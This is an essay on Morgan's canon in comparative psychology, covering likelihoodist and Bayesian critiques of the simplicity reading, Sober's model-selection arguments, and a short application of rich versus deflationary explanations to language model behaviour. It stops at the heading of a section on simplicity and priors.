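# Morgan's Canon Without Simplicity: Likelihoodist and Evidentialist Critiques, and What They Imply for Language Models

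## What does Morgan's canon say, and why is it read as a rule of simplicity?

Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon for comparative psychology, which compares the minds of different species. Under this rule, a psychologist should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one can explain it. The usual defence of the rule is that lower explanations are simpler. Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick, have replied that simplicity gives no general reason to prefer the lower explanation, and that evidence should decide between the two. People now offer similar higher and lower explanations for the behaviour of language models.

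### The rule and the dog at the gate

The usually cited wording of the canon comes from Morgan's 1894 textbook, *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. Morgan wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to "one which stands lower in the psychological scale".

The standard illustration is Morgan's own dog, who happened to lift the latch of a gate with his head and got out. Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, reproduces Morgan's picture of the scene, a "happy escape" that in time became a habit. The dog learned to open the gate by repeating a lucky movement, so the trick can be explained without assuming that he understood latches. Someone who saw only the finished trick might well conclude that he did.

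George Romanes, the physiologist who took up Darwin's work on animal minds, had credited cats that opened latches with mechanical understanding, and the American psychologist Edward Thorndike denounced him for it in 1898. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, thinks that many psychologists today, knowing Thorndike's laboratory results, would side with Thorndike. Romanes worked largely from anecdotes that correspondents sent him, and Morgan had complained about these well before he formulated his canon. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe one of Morgan's examples from 1886. An orangutan had untied three knots that made a rope too short to reach a key, and the witness reported that the ape had recognised what stood in his way. Morgan said it was a fact that the ape untied the knots, but an inference that he recognised the obstacle, and another witness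 might not have drawn it.

### Higher and lower

Morgan ranked mental faculties on a scale that he thought evolution had produced. His book covers them in ascending order, from association and memory to the perception of relations, conceptual thought and reason. The distinction that mattered most to him was between intelligence, by which he meant profiting from experience by trial and error, and reason, which required an animal to grasp how one thing bears on another. The dog at the gate was intelligent in this sense. In 1894 Morgan concluded that animals probably do not reason, though he offered this view "in no dogmatic spirit" and said that the evidence so far did not justify attributing reason to them.

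Psychologists now use a different vocabulary. The lower explanation is usually associative learning, which means forming links between events, or between actions and their results. A cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opening has linked the sound with food, and the dog linked a movement of his head with getting out. The higher explanation varies. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, observes that when psychologists call a process "more sophisticated", they typically mean that adult humans evidently have it. One such process is mind-reading, also called theory of mind, which means representing what others see, know or believe. A woman who tells her husband where the car keys are because she realises he did not see her move them is mind-reading. Another is metacognition, which means representing or monitoring one's own mental states. A student uses it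 when she skips an exam question because she can tell that she does not know the answer.

The two kinds of explanation often compete to explain the same behaviour. Scrub jays hide food, and when other jays are nearby they either refrain from hiding it or come back later, alone, to move it. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, describes two possible explanations. The jay may reason that the onlooker will remember the hiding place and intends to steal the food (mind-reading), or it may only have learned that food tends to vanish when other jays have been around (association). Elske van der Vaart and colleagues tested a third in a 2012 computer simulation, in which the presence of other birds raises stress, and stress makes a jay hide and re-hide food more often. The simulated bird behaved like the real ones in the laboratory. There may therefore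 be several lower explanations, and a psychologist who has ruled out one of them is not yet justified in accepting the higher one.

The rule is less strict than its reputation. Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of it, some much stricter than others. In the 1903 edition Morgan added a rider, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes in full. It says that a psychologist may still interpret an activity in terms of higher processes, given "independent evidence" that they occur in that animal. The rider explains why we do not apply the canon to our neighbours. We may wonder whether a neighbour's kind act had a high or low motive, but we already know that people are capable of both. Morgan thought nobody yet knew whether animals were. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, complains that readers have often taken the canon for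 a blanket condemnation of mentalistic explanation, meaning explanation by what an animal thinks, wants or feels. Morgan was not condemning such explanation, since he regarded even the lower faculties as mental.

### Morgan on simplicity

The canon does not mention simplicity, but Morgan discussed it one page later, in an objection he expected. According to this objection, it is simpler to suppose that a clever animal reasons than to explain its cleverness by long and complicated practical experience, so the canon makes us ignore the simplest explanation.

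Morgan conceded that the appeal to reason may seem simpler in many cases, and he thought this was why so many people naively adopted it. But he denied that this counted for anything, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Thomas recounts two comparisons Morgan gave. It is simpler to say that a creator made the species by decree than that they evolved by a slow and indirect process, and simpler to say that an earthquake opened the canyon of the Colorado than that a stream wore it away over long ages and through changing weather. In each case the simpler explanation has a single dramatic cause, and Morgan took it to be false.

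The human-like explanation of behaviour is simple in the same way. "He knows how the latch works" is short and easy to understand for anyone who has opened a gate, whereas the associative account has to include the accident, the escape and the gradual growth of a habit. *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that has chewed a shoe and will not meet its owner's eye. On Morgan's view, the simplest explanation is that the dog knows what it has done. A lower explanation would have to include what earlier scoldings had taught the dog about looking away. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, calls this kind of simplicity "anthropomorphic", because the simpler hypothesis is the one whose processes most resemble our own, and says that Morgan intended his canon to dismiss it.

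Historians disagree about why Morgan adopted the canon, but none of the motives they propose is a preference for simple explanations. *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason* (Radick 2000) traces the rule to a first announcement in August 1892 and argues that it rested on the Oxford philologist Max Müller's doctrine that reason and language go together and that only humans have either. Animals lacked language, so they probably lacked reason, which justified a cautious rule. By 1894 Morgan had dropped that argument and was basing the canon on evolution instead, which he thought could give different species very different minds. Radick attributes the switch to Richard Garner, an American naturalist who had gone to the Congo planning to record the speech of gorillas and chimpanzees on an Edison phonograph. Recordings of ape language would have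 undermined the argument from Müller's doctrine. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich put more weight on Morgan's turn from anecdotes to experiments in those same years, and hold that the canon makes sense only as part of that experimental programme.

### How the canon became a razor

Ockham's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to choose the explanation with the fewest assumptions. Psychologists were confusing Morgan's canon with it, or with a general "law of parsimony", almost from the start. Thomas finds instances in 1899 and 1908, but he lays much of the blame on Edwin Boring, whose *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) linked canon, law and razor together. Boring's book, Thomas says, undoubtedly led many animal psychologists astray. Another psychologist, Adams, had managed in 1928 to say both that Morgan plainly intended the canon as an adaptation of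 the law of parsimony and that the canon had nothing to do with that law and might sometimes work against it. Corrections appeared in 1954 and 1963, and most psychologists seem to have overlooked them. (Ockham fared no better. The famous Latin sentence about not multiplying entities without necessity has never turned up in his surviving works.)

Thomas treats all this as plain misrepresentation. Halina says only that Morgan's intention is a matter of debate. This more cautious view has some merit, because the meaning of "simple" had shifted. Morgan meant the familiar explanation that first comes to a human mind, whereas his successors mean the one that uses fewer or more basic processes. Associative learning looks basic because, as Halina notes, nearly all vertebrates have it, and so do honeybees and cuttlefish. A psychologist can therefore agree with Morgan that familiarity proves nothing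 and still call association the simpler hypothesis. But Morgan's remark about truth applies equally to both kinds of simplicity, so anyone who justifies the canon by parsimony has to explain why a hypothesis with fewer or more basic processes should be more likely to be true.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

The canon is also commonly read as a guard against anthropomorphism, which means crediting non-humans with human mental traits, usually in error. Saying that a car refuses to start out of spite is a harmless example. This reading fits Morgan's suspicion of explanations that come too easily but, as Thomas points out, it fits his method less well. Morgan held that psychologists learn about minds first by introspection and must then interpret animals' conduct in the light of that experience, so his method required some anthropomorphism. The canon was not an attack on Romanes either.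 Morgan regarded him as a friend and mentor, and praised his patience in collecting data after Romanes died.

The opposite error, refusing to credit a non-human with mental traits it does have, had no name for a long time until the primatologist Frans de Waal called it anthropodenial. Someone who insists that a yelping dog with a broken leg feels nothing makes this error. Read as a safeguard, the canon protects only against anthropomorphism. Whether that is a fault depends on which error psychologists are more prone to make, which is an empirical question.

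### What psychologists now make of it

Philosophers who criticise the canon rely on claims about what psychologists believe and do, but until recently hardly anyone had asked psychologists about them. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey of 210 researchers, of whom over 70% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important in interpreting experiments. In written comments, however, many called the canon ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly, and most of those who defended it were in fact defending a related principle, such as parsimony.

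In *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon, the role parsimony should play in interpreting behaviour, and the supposed divide between associative processes and "cognitive" ones such as mind-reading. Halina, one of the survey's authors, cites it in calling parsimony the dominant reading of the canon today. Writers on the canon commonly take "lower" to mean associative and "higher" to mean cognitive, but the practitioners do not appear to understand the canon in that way. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than they used to, though the comparison with the past is shaky because few systematic studies of practitioners exist. An argument against always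 preferring association to cognition may therefore miss what many working psychologists mean by the canon, while an argument against parsimony addresses the prevailing reading.

### Language models

A language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its behaviour can be explained in the same two ways as the jay's. Suppose that a user describes a woman whose brother moved her keys while she was out, and asks where she will look for them, and the model answers that she will look where she left them. On the richer reading, the model represents what the woman believes, and is mind-reading. On the deflationary reading, it has learned from many similar stories which words tend to follow which. Similarly, when the model writes that it is unsure of an answer, this can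 be read as metacognition or as a phrase that people often use at such points. Morgan argued in 1886 that we can use language to check our guesses about other people's minds, but not about animals' minds. A language model does use language, but it learned that language from human writing, so its statements about itself are also behaviour that needs explaining.

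## When does evidence favour one explanation of behaviour over another?

Sober's criticism of the canon rests on comparing explanations by how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the explanation and write it Pr(E|H), where E is the evidence, H is the hypothesis, and the vertical bar means "given". For example, if a quarter of philosophy students are introverts, the probability that one picked at random is an introvert is 0.25. People can agree on this likelihood even if they disagree about how many philosophy students are introverts, and that is much of the appeal of likelihoods.

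### The law of likelihood

The law of likelihood uses these probabilities to compare two hypotheses, H1 and H2. Evidence E favours H1 over H2 exactly when

Pr(E|H1) > Pr(E|H2).

The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the logic of support in 1965. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H1. A ratio of 1 means it favours neither hypothesis. Likelihoodism is the view that scientists should assess evidence by comparing likelihoods, without needing to know how probable the hypotheses were to begin with. Some likelihoodists, following the statistician Richard Royall, count a ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence, though *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) warns against attaching much significance to the number.

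The law is comparative, so a low likelihood does not count against a hypothesis unless some rival has a higher one. Tokhadze gives the example of two people who share a gene variant that only one person in 10,000 carries. The probability that both carry it is about 1 in 20,000 if they are siblings and 1 in 100 million if they are unrelated. The shared variant is improbable on both hypotheses, but it favours the sibling hypothesis by a ratio of 5,000. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's 2008 book *Evidence and Evolution*, Brigandt regards it as one of Sober's central lessons that scientists can test a hypothesis only against its rivals. Any exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses is extremely improbable even if the coin is fair, so that improbability alone is no reason to think the coin is biased.

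According to Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, animal psychologists generally start from the null hypothesis that the animal lacks the capacity in question, and keep it unless the data overturn it. Some scholars worry that this biases the field against crediting animals with such capacities. Under the law of likelihood, by contrast, neither hypothesis is the default, and the psychologist has to work out how probable the result is under each.

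### Gremlins in the attic

Suppose you hear a noise from the attic and consider the hypothesis that gremlins are up there bowling. If they are, there will probably be noise, so the hypothesis has a very high likelihood. But the noise does not make it at all probable that there are gremlins in the attic. The example is Sober's, and Pigliucci (2008), in *probability of gremlins*, thinks that confusing a hypothesis's likelihood with its probability underlies much pseudoscience. Believers in UFOs, for example, conclude that strange lights in the night sky are probably an alien spaceship because a spaceship would account for them very well.

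The confusion is between Pr(E|H), the probability of the noise given gremlins, and Pr(H|E), the probability of gremlins given the noise. The second is the posterior probability of the hypothesis, meaning how probable it is once we have taken the evidence into account. To calculate it we also need the prior probability, Pr(H), which is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Bayes' theorem connects them, and for two competing hypotheses its most convenient form is

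Pr(H1|E) / Pr(H2|E) = [Pr(E|H1) / Pr(E|H2)] × [Pr(H1) / Pr(H2)].

The left side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable H1 is than H2 after the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that gremlins would make a noise with probability 0.9 and squirrels, which are often quiet, with probability 0.3. The noise then favours gremlins by a ratio of 3. But if gremlins were initially a billion times less probable than squirrels, they are still more than 300 million times less probable after the noise.

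Bayesians hold that scientists should assign priors and update them by Bayes' theorem. They can accept the law of likelihood too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the law follows from their theory because evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio. Bayesians and likelihoodists disagree about whether scientists may use priors that rest only on personal opinion.

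### Evidence, belief and action

Royall separated three questions that people tend to confuse: which hypothesis the present evidence supports, what you should believe, and what you should do.

Tokhadze illustrates the difference between questions about evidence, belief and action with a patient, Eve, who has tested positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who do not, so the result favours disease over no disease by a ratio of 19 to 1. But if only one person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that Eve has it is only about 0.2%, and her doctor should not believe that she does. What the doctor should do also depends on the treatment. A harmless ointment may be worth prescribing anyway, but a drug that injures healthy people would not be.

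Morgan's canon could be an answer to any of these questions. It might mean that the evidence favours the lower explanation, that the lower explanation is more probable overall, or that psychologists do less harm by working as if it were true. An argument for the canon in one of these senses may not support it in the others.

### A worked example

Some scrub jays move their hidden food after another jay has been nearby. Suppose mind-reading and associative learning are the only two possible explanations, and each gives this behaviour a probability of 0.9 (an invented number). The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 1 doesn't change them, so the behaviour isn't evidence for either explanation, however many times psychologists observe it.

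Now suppose they run another test, with the other jay nearby but a screen blocking its view of the hiding place. A jay that represents what others see has little reason to move its food, whereas a jay that associates company with losing food should move it as usual. Suppose the jay leaves the food alone, and this result has probability 0.8 on H and 0.2 on L. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the evidence now favours the higher explanation.

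How much that should change someone's mind depends on their prior. A sceptic with a prior of 0.1 for H starts at odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The sceptic should take the higher explanation more seriously than before but still think it is probably false. The table shows the same calculation for other priors, and for a second, independent result that is equally strong evidence.

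| Prior probability of H | After one result | After two results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The canon would have had psychologists prefer L after the first test. L could account for the behaviour, with a likelihood of 0.9, but so could H, and the evidence did not favour L. If H had given the behaviour a probability of 0.99, the evidence would have slightly favoured H, although L could still account for it. So a lower explanation can account for some behaviour without being better supported. The same is true of higher explanations, as the gremlins show. A psychologist who prefers L after the first test must be relying on something other than that behaviour, such as a higher prior for L. Sober allows that simplicity can sometimes be relevant, but only where there is a specific reason why it should be. Fitzpatrick's alternative to the canon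 is to endorse neither explanation until the evidence favours one.

### Why "it has a theory of mind" predicts nothing by itself

The worked example assumed its likelihoods, but in practice they are hard to determine. For example, the hypothesis that a jay has a theory of mind does not by itself fix the probability that the jay will move its food. That probability is high if the jay also expects onlookers to steal and thinks the food is worth moving, but low if it thinks the onlooker is its mate and does not mind sharing. Philosophers call these added claims auxiliary assumptions, and without them many hypotheses give no definite probability to anything we could observe.

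Sober developed this point in discussing intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer produced living things. As Brigandt explains, the bare claim that some intelligence influenced the history of life assigns no probability to the existence of eyes. William Paley, the best-known early defender of the design argument, could get a probability only by assuming that the designer had certain goals and abilities. Sober objects that these assumptions need independent support, meaning evidence that presupposes neither the hypothesis under test nor the observation used to test it. Archaeologists can tell a stone tool from a naturally broken stone because they know much about how people work stone, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a supernatural designer. The same objection rules out a popular argument against design, that no competent designer would have made the panda's clumsy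 thumb, because that argument assumes we know what the designer was trying to do.

The position with animals is better, because psychologists can investigate the assumptions. They can find out separately whether jays steal from each other, and whether a particular jay treats its mate differently from a stranger. Until they have done so, whether a jay moves its food is not evidence for or against mind-reading.

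Lower explanations need auxiliary assumptions too. The associative account of the jay makes the behaviour probable only if the jay has lost food when other jays were around. A hand-raised bird that behaved the same way but had never lost food would be a problem for this account. "It is only association" is about as vague as "it has a theory of mind" until someone says which events the animal has linked and when it had the chance to link them.

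Likelihoods are also harder to work out if the lower explanation is just that some lower process or other is responsible. Tokhadze points out that "the coin is fair" gives heads a definite probability, whereas "the coin is not fair" covers every possible bias, so its likelihood depends on how probable each bias is. Association and stress, the two lower explanations of the jay's behaviour, may give the same result very different probabilities. To work out their combined likelihood, a psychologist needs priors, which likelihoodists hoped to avoid. It is better to test the higher explanation against each specific rival in turn.

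None of this requires exact numbers. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* gives the example of the chemist Lavoisier, who judged, without using any statistics, that his data were good evidence against the phlogiston theory of combustion. A psychologist can apply the law if they can defend the judgement that a result is more probable on one explanation than on the other, even if exact probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.2 would be guesses.

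### Objections to the law itself

Some critics deny that the law is correct even as an account of evidence. Brigandt, drawing on the philosopher Branden Fitelson, mentions cases in which the evidence proves one hypothesis but is more probable on another. If the evidence is that a card drawn from a pack is a spade, its probability is 1 on the hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades, but only a half on the hypothesis that the card is black. The law therefore says the evidence favours the ace, although it proves that the card is black and leaves the ace improbable. The problem arises because the two hypotheses are compatible, and the version of the law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers only incompatible ones. This restriction matters for animals because a jay might both associate company with loss and represent what other jays see. The lower hypothesis therefore has to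 be that association produces the behaviour without mind-reading.

Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, objects that scientists often compare hypotheses they already know to be false, because all of them are idealised. In those cases, it makes little sense to ask which one the evidence favours as true. Vassend argues that likelihoods can also mislead about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. For example, an engineer whose building must survive the worst storm wants the model of wind speed with the smallest maximum error, but likelihoods may favour a model with a smaller average error. Simple models of association and of mind-reading are surely idealised too, so a favourable likelihood ratio may show only that one of them is the better approximation for some purposes.

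Deborah Mayo objects in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) that anyone who looks for a better-fitting rival hypothesis can easily find one. In the screen test, a sceptic who has seen the result might propose that the jay links loss only with onlookers that have a clear line of sight. This new lower explanation could also give the result a probability of 0.8, which would bring the ratio back to 1. The law of likelihood does not penalise a hypothesis for being devised to fit the result. The psychologist can still object that the new hypothesis had a low prior, or run another test for which the two explanations predict different results.

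### Can likelihoodists say what to believe?

The main objection to likelihoodism concerns Royall's second question. A likelihoodist can report that the screen test favours mind-reading by a ratio of 4, but can't say whether to believe that jays read minds. Gregory Gandenberger's *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016) argues that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without priors. According to his *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (2015), we want a method to respect what the data mean as evidence, guide belief or action directly, and use only inputs that have a basis in evidence, but likelihoodists give up the guidance and Bayesians allow inputs without such a basis. On this view, the significance tests common in science fail to respect the evidence because their results can depend on when the experimenter had planned to stop collecting data.

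Gandenberger thinks a likelihoodist cannot simply say that we should believe whichever hypothesis the evidence favours strongly enough. Tokhadze explains why, using the example of a machine that holds ten numbered tickets and selects some of them. On its first run it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. If it selects at random, this result had a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it was bound to select exactly those tickets, the probability was 1. The evidence favours the second hypothesis by a ratio of 1,024, but it would be absurd to believe it after one run, since some hypothesis of that kind would have fitted any result. Raising the threshold for belief does not help, because a machine with more tickets would produce a bigger ratio. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, offers a proof that no rule based on likelihoods alone can meet even minimal requirements for guiding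 our commitments to hypotheses.

Sober accepts that likelihoods do not settle what to believe. He advises us to be Bayesians when there is empirical support for the priors, and otherwise to "change the subject" and ask only what the evidence favours. Health records can supply a prior for tuberculosis, but we have nothing similar for Einstein's theory of relativity. We would have a prior, Sober remarks, if God had drawn the true theory from an urn whose contents we knew, but nobody thinks that happened. Treating all the possibilities as equally probable doesn't help, because the priors then depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we compare one higher and one lower explanation of the jay's behaviour, each gets a half. If we split the lower explanation into association and stress, the higher one drops to a third, though we have learned nothing about jays. Mark Taper and Subhash Lele reply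 more bluntly, in a passage that Daniël Lakens quotes in *Likelihoods*, a chapter of his statistics textbook. They say they barely care what anyone believes, and write that "what we are interested in is what you can show".

This position is consistent but hard to follow in practice. Brigandt observes that scientists treat "the evidence favours H1" as a reason to accept H1, whatever the philosophers intended. People who ask whether jays read minds also usually want to know whether it is true, not just which hypothesis the evidence favours.

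As a compromise, Tokhadze proposes that we can judge one hypothesis more probable than another with only a rough idea of the ratio between their priors, without knowing either prior. Tokhadze applies this to a brain-imaging study of moral dilemmas. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it. One explanation is that pushing someone provokes more emotion, and another is that people apply a single moral rule that gives different verdicts in the two cases. The scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered pushing. Nobody has a well-founded prior for either explanation, but if the two were about equally probable before the scans, the emotional explanation is now more probable. The same reasoning applies to the ticket machine, where the hypothesis that it had to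 select exactly 0, 4, 6 and 8 started out much less probable than its rival.

The compromise works only where people can agree on a rough ratio of prior probabilities, and Tokhadze grants that often they cannot. Agreement seems hard to reach for higher and lower explanations of animal behaviour. In the worked example, the sceptic's prior odds on mind-reading were 1 to 9, so mind-reading would become the more probable explanation only if the likelihood ratio in its favour were above 9. Someone who thought the two explanations equally probable at the outset would need only a ratio above 1. Much of the dispute over the canon is about which prior odds are right, and likelihoods cannot settle that. Tokhadze suggests that scientists can estimate prior odds from objective features of the hypotheses, including simplicity. If lower explanations are simpler, and simpler explanations of behaviour are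 more probable at the outset, the canon can be defended on those grounds.

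## Can simplicity itself be a reason to prefer the lower explanation?

In a 1990 essay, *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, Sober argued that simplicity counts in favour of a hypothesis only where background assumptions about the subject tie it to something more basic, such as a higher likelihood or a higher prior. These assumptions differ from one subject to another. Sober illustrates this with Aristotle's point that a good general and a good flute player need not share any quality that makes them both good.

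The essay gives the example of musk oxen, whose males form a ring around the females and young when wolves attack. One explanation is group selection, in which herds that formed rings outlasted herds that did not, even though the ring put the males at risk. In 1966 the biologist George Williams offered another. An ox big enough to face a wolf does best to stand its ground and a smaller one does best to run, so the ring forms because each animal is protecting itself. Williams preferred this explanation because he considered it more parsimonious, and he cited Morgan's canon in support.

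If that makes it more likely to be true, the reason must lie in the priors, since both explanations lead us to expect the ring. As Sober reconstructs the argument, group selection can produce self-sacrifice only if there are many groups, the groups differ enough, and they die out and found new groups fast enough to outpace the spread of selfish individuals within them. Williams thought that natural populations seldom meet these conditions. This is a claim about biology, and the argument doesn't apply to populations that do meet the conditions, as some biologists think many insects do.

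In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), Sober no longer proposed to do without the razor, but he still thought it needed this kind of backing. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober 2018) summarises three ways to provide it: a simpler hypothesis may have a higher likelihood, predict new data more accurately, or have a higher prior. Anyone who defends the canon as a rule of simplicity needs at least one of these to be true of lower explanations in general.

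### Do simpler hypotheses have higher likelihoods?

Suppose two people are both unhappy at work. They may have the same boss or different bosses, and one boss is a simpler hypothesis than two. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that half of all bosses are strict, and that each person is unhappy with probability 0.8 under a strict boss and 0.2 under a lenient one. If they share a boss, the probability that both are unhappy is

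½ (0.8 × 0.8) + ½ (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34.

If they have different bosses, each is unhappy with probability 0.5, so both are unhappy with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The evidence therefore favours the simpler hypothesis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out general assumptions under which a common cause has a higher likelihood than separate causes.

Those assumptions do not always hold. In a 2015 lecture carried by PBS Wisconsin, Sober varied the story so that a strict boss makes the first person more likely to be unhappy but the second less likely. If we swap the second person's two probabilities, the probability that both are unhappy is only 0.16 if they share a boss, but still 0.25 if they have different bosses. The evidence now favours two bosses, although the one-boss hypothesis is as simple as before. Sober's other example is a gene that makes its carriers almost infertile. If two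 people both have the gene, they are less likely to be siblings, because a parent who carried it would probably not have had two children.

This does not help the canon much, because psychologists usually appeal to it when both explanations can account for the behaviour. If both make the behaviour equally probable, there is no difference in likelihood for simplicity to explain. A common cause can also be a sophisticated one. In his 2026 entry on Ockham's razor for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sober discusses changes in children at about 18 months. They start to sort objects into categories and to ask what everything is called. At around the same age, they begin to find objects that someone has moved out of sight and to use the word "gone". Sober says that two changes that go together are evidence of a common cause, but that this leaves open what the cause is. Some psychologists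 think it is a new way of representing the world, which would not be a low process.

### Do simpler hypotheses predict better?

Suppose you time your journey to work on ten days, then devise a rule that predicts the time from the weekday, the weather, when you got up and what you had for breakfast. With enough adjustments, the rule will match all ten journeys exactly, but it will probably predict next week's badly because some of the variation it matches was due to chance. Statisticians call this overfitting. Models with many adjustable parameters, the numbers researchers set to fit the data, are especially prone to it.

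Model selection deals with this by scoring models on their fit to the data, less a penalty for adjustable parameters. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed the best-known score in the 1970s:

Akaike score of M = log Pr(data | L(M)) − k.

Here L(M) is the model M with its parameters set to the values that make the data most probable, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike proved, from fairly general assumptions, that this score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data, meaning that it is not systematically too high or too low.

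In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* (2009), Sober illustrates the score with an imaginary study of lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. Fifty of the smokers exposed to asbestos get the disease, as do 30 of the other smokers, 20 of the non-smokers exposed to asbestos and 3 of the other non-smokers. The table gives the scores for five models of these data, using natural logarithms and leaving out a constant common to all five. A score closer to zero is better.

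| Model | Parameters (k) | Log-likelihood | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos matters | 1 | −478.6 | −479.6 |
| Only asbestos matters | 2 | −471.6 | −473.6 |
| Only smoking matters | 2 | −461.5 | −463.5 |
| Both matter, and their effects add up | 3 | −451.8 | −454.8 |
| Both matter, and they also interact | 4 | −451.7 | −455.7 |

The last model fits the data perfectly, but the one before it has the best score. Adding the interaction improves the log-likelihood by less than 0.1 and incurs a one-point penalty. The two simplest models that include a cause do worse still, because leaving out a real cause worsens the fit by far more than it reduces the penalty for parameters. The score therefore determines how much extra fit a model needs to make up for each extra parameter, as well as breaking ties.

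The Akaike score does not favour lower explanations as such. The canon favours one kind of parameter, whereas the score depends on the number of parameters. The smoking model and the asbestos model each have two, so they receive the same penalty, and calling asbestos a "higher" kind of cause than smoking would not change that. Sober makes the same point with imaginary chimpanzees that can give food to themselves, a neighbour, both or neither. A model in which they care only about themselves and one in which they care only about others each have two parameters. If the selfish model scores better, it does so because it fits the chimpanzees' behaviour better.

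The number of causes doesn't matter either, unless it changes the number of parameters. Suppose many genes affect whether an animal survives to adulthood, and each favourable copy of a gene raises its chances by the same amount. However many genes there are, a model needs only two parameters, one for the chance of survival with no favourable copies and one for the amount each copy adds. Similarly, a model that credits an animal with an extra mental process may need no more parameters than its rival, or even fewer. Sober compares two models of chimpanzee behaviour. The one that attributes to chimpanzees beliefs about what others see has two parameters, and the one that doesn't has six.

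He therefore suggests a replacement for the canon. If a model with only lower processes fits the data as well as one with the same parameters plus extra ones for higher processes, psychologists should prefer the first. But if adding a higher process reduces the total number of parameters without worsening the fit, the higher explanation is more parsimonious. This rule is reasonable, but it favours the model with fewer parameters whether its processes are higher or lower.

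The Akaike score also estimates how well a model will predict new data, whereas the canon is about which explanation of the animal's behavior is true. In the 2015 lecture, Sober asks his audience to imagine two huge fields of corn, with samples of 100 plants averaging 56 inches in one field and 52 in the other. In one model the average heights of the two fields are exactly equal, and the other model allows any difference. We know before measuring anything that the first model is false, because two fields of thousands of plants will never have exactly the same average. It may still predict the next samples better if the difference between the first ones was mostly due to chance. So even if a model without mind-reading had the better score, that would not show that the animal does not read minds.

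### Belot's objection

In *Sober as a Judge* (2016), a review of *Ockham's Razors*, Belot doubts that the Akaike score shows parsimony to be relevant even to prediction. He bases his argument on cross-validation, another popular method for choosing models. The statistician leaves out one data point, fits each model to the rest, and measures its error in predicting the missing point. After repeating this for every point, the statistician chooses the model with the smallest sum of squared errors. Cross-validation doesn't require counting parameters, but for a wide range of problems it selects the same model as the Akaike score once the data set is large enough.

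Belot argues that if the success of the Akaike score with large data sets shows that parsimony is relevant to prediction, the equal success of cross-validation shows that it is irrelevant. He compares this with estimating how biased a coin is. You can use the proportion of heads in all the tosses, which ignores their order. Or you can discard every toss whose position is a prime number and use the proportion of heads in the rest, in which case order affects the estimate. Both methods are virtually certain to converge on the truth, so their long-run success doesn't show whether order matters. Belot concludes that Sober must either accept that parsimony is both relevant and irrelevant, or settle for a verdict of "not proven".

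Sober had anticipated part of this. A footnote in his book mentions that the two methods agree for large data sets, and *Replies to Kristin Andrews's, Gordon Belot's, and Patrick Forber's reviews* (2016) cites the 1977 paper on their equivalence. Sober also concedes in the book that Akaike's theorem does not by itself justify using the score, which might be right on average but vary wildly from one data set to the next. He allows that other theorems could supply the missing justification. Belot replies that this makes the conclusion conditional on theorems nobody has yet proved. He doubts that they will single out methods that count parameters, because cross-validation is as efficient as the Akaike score in many situations.

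The footnote says only that cross-validation makes no "overt" use of parsimony, and the word "overt" suggests a better answer. An overfitted model predicts the missing points badly, so cross-validation penalises needless parameters without counting them. On this view, the number of parameters is a sign that a model may overfit, but there are other ways to check. This fits Sober's general thesis that parsimony matters only because of something else. But it means a psychologist who can test predictions directly needs parsimony less. Cross-validation, like the Akaike score, also does not distinguish between parameters that represent higher and lower processes.

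Adding parameters does not always make a model's predictions worse, either. Dubova, Ross and colleagues (2025) reconsider the preference for simple explanations in light of the success of highly complex models in predicting protein shapes and forecasting the climate. They highlight the surprising benefits of models with more parameters than data. Akaike's method does not cover such models because it requires a single best setting for each parameter. When there are too few data, many settings fit equally well, just as infinitely many straight lines pass through a single point.

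### Do simpler hypotheses have higher priors?

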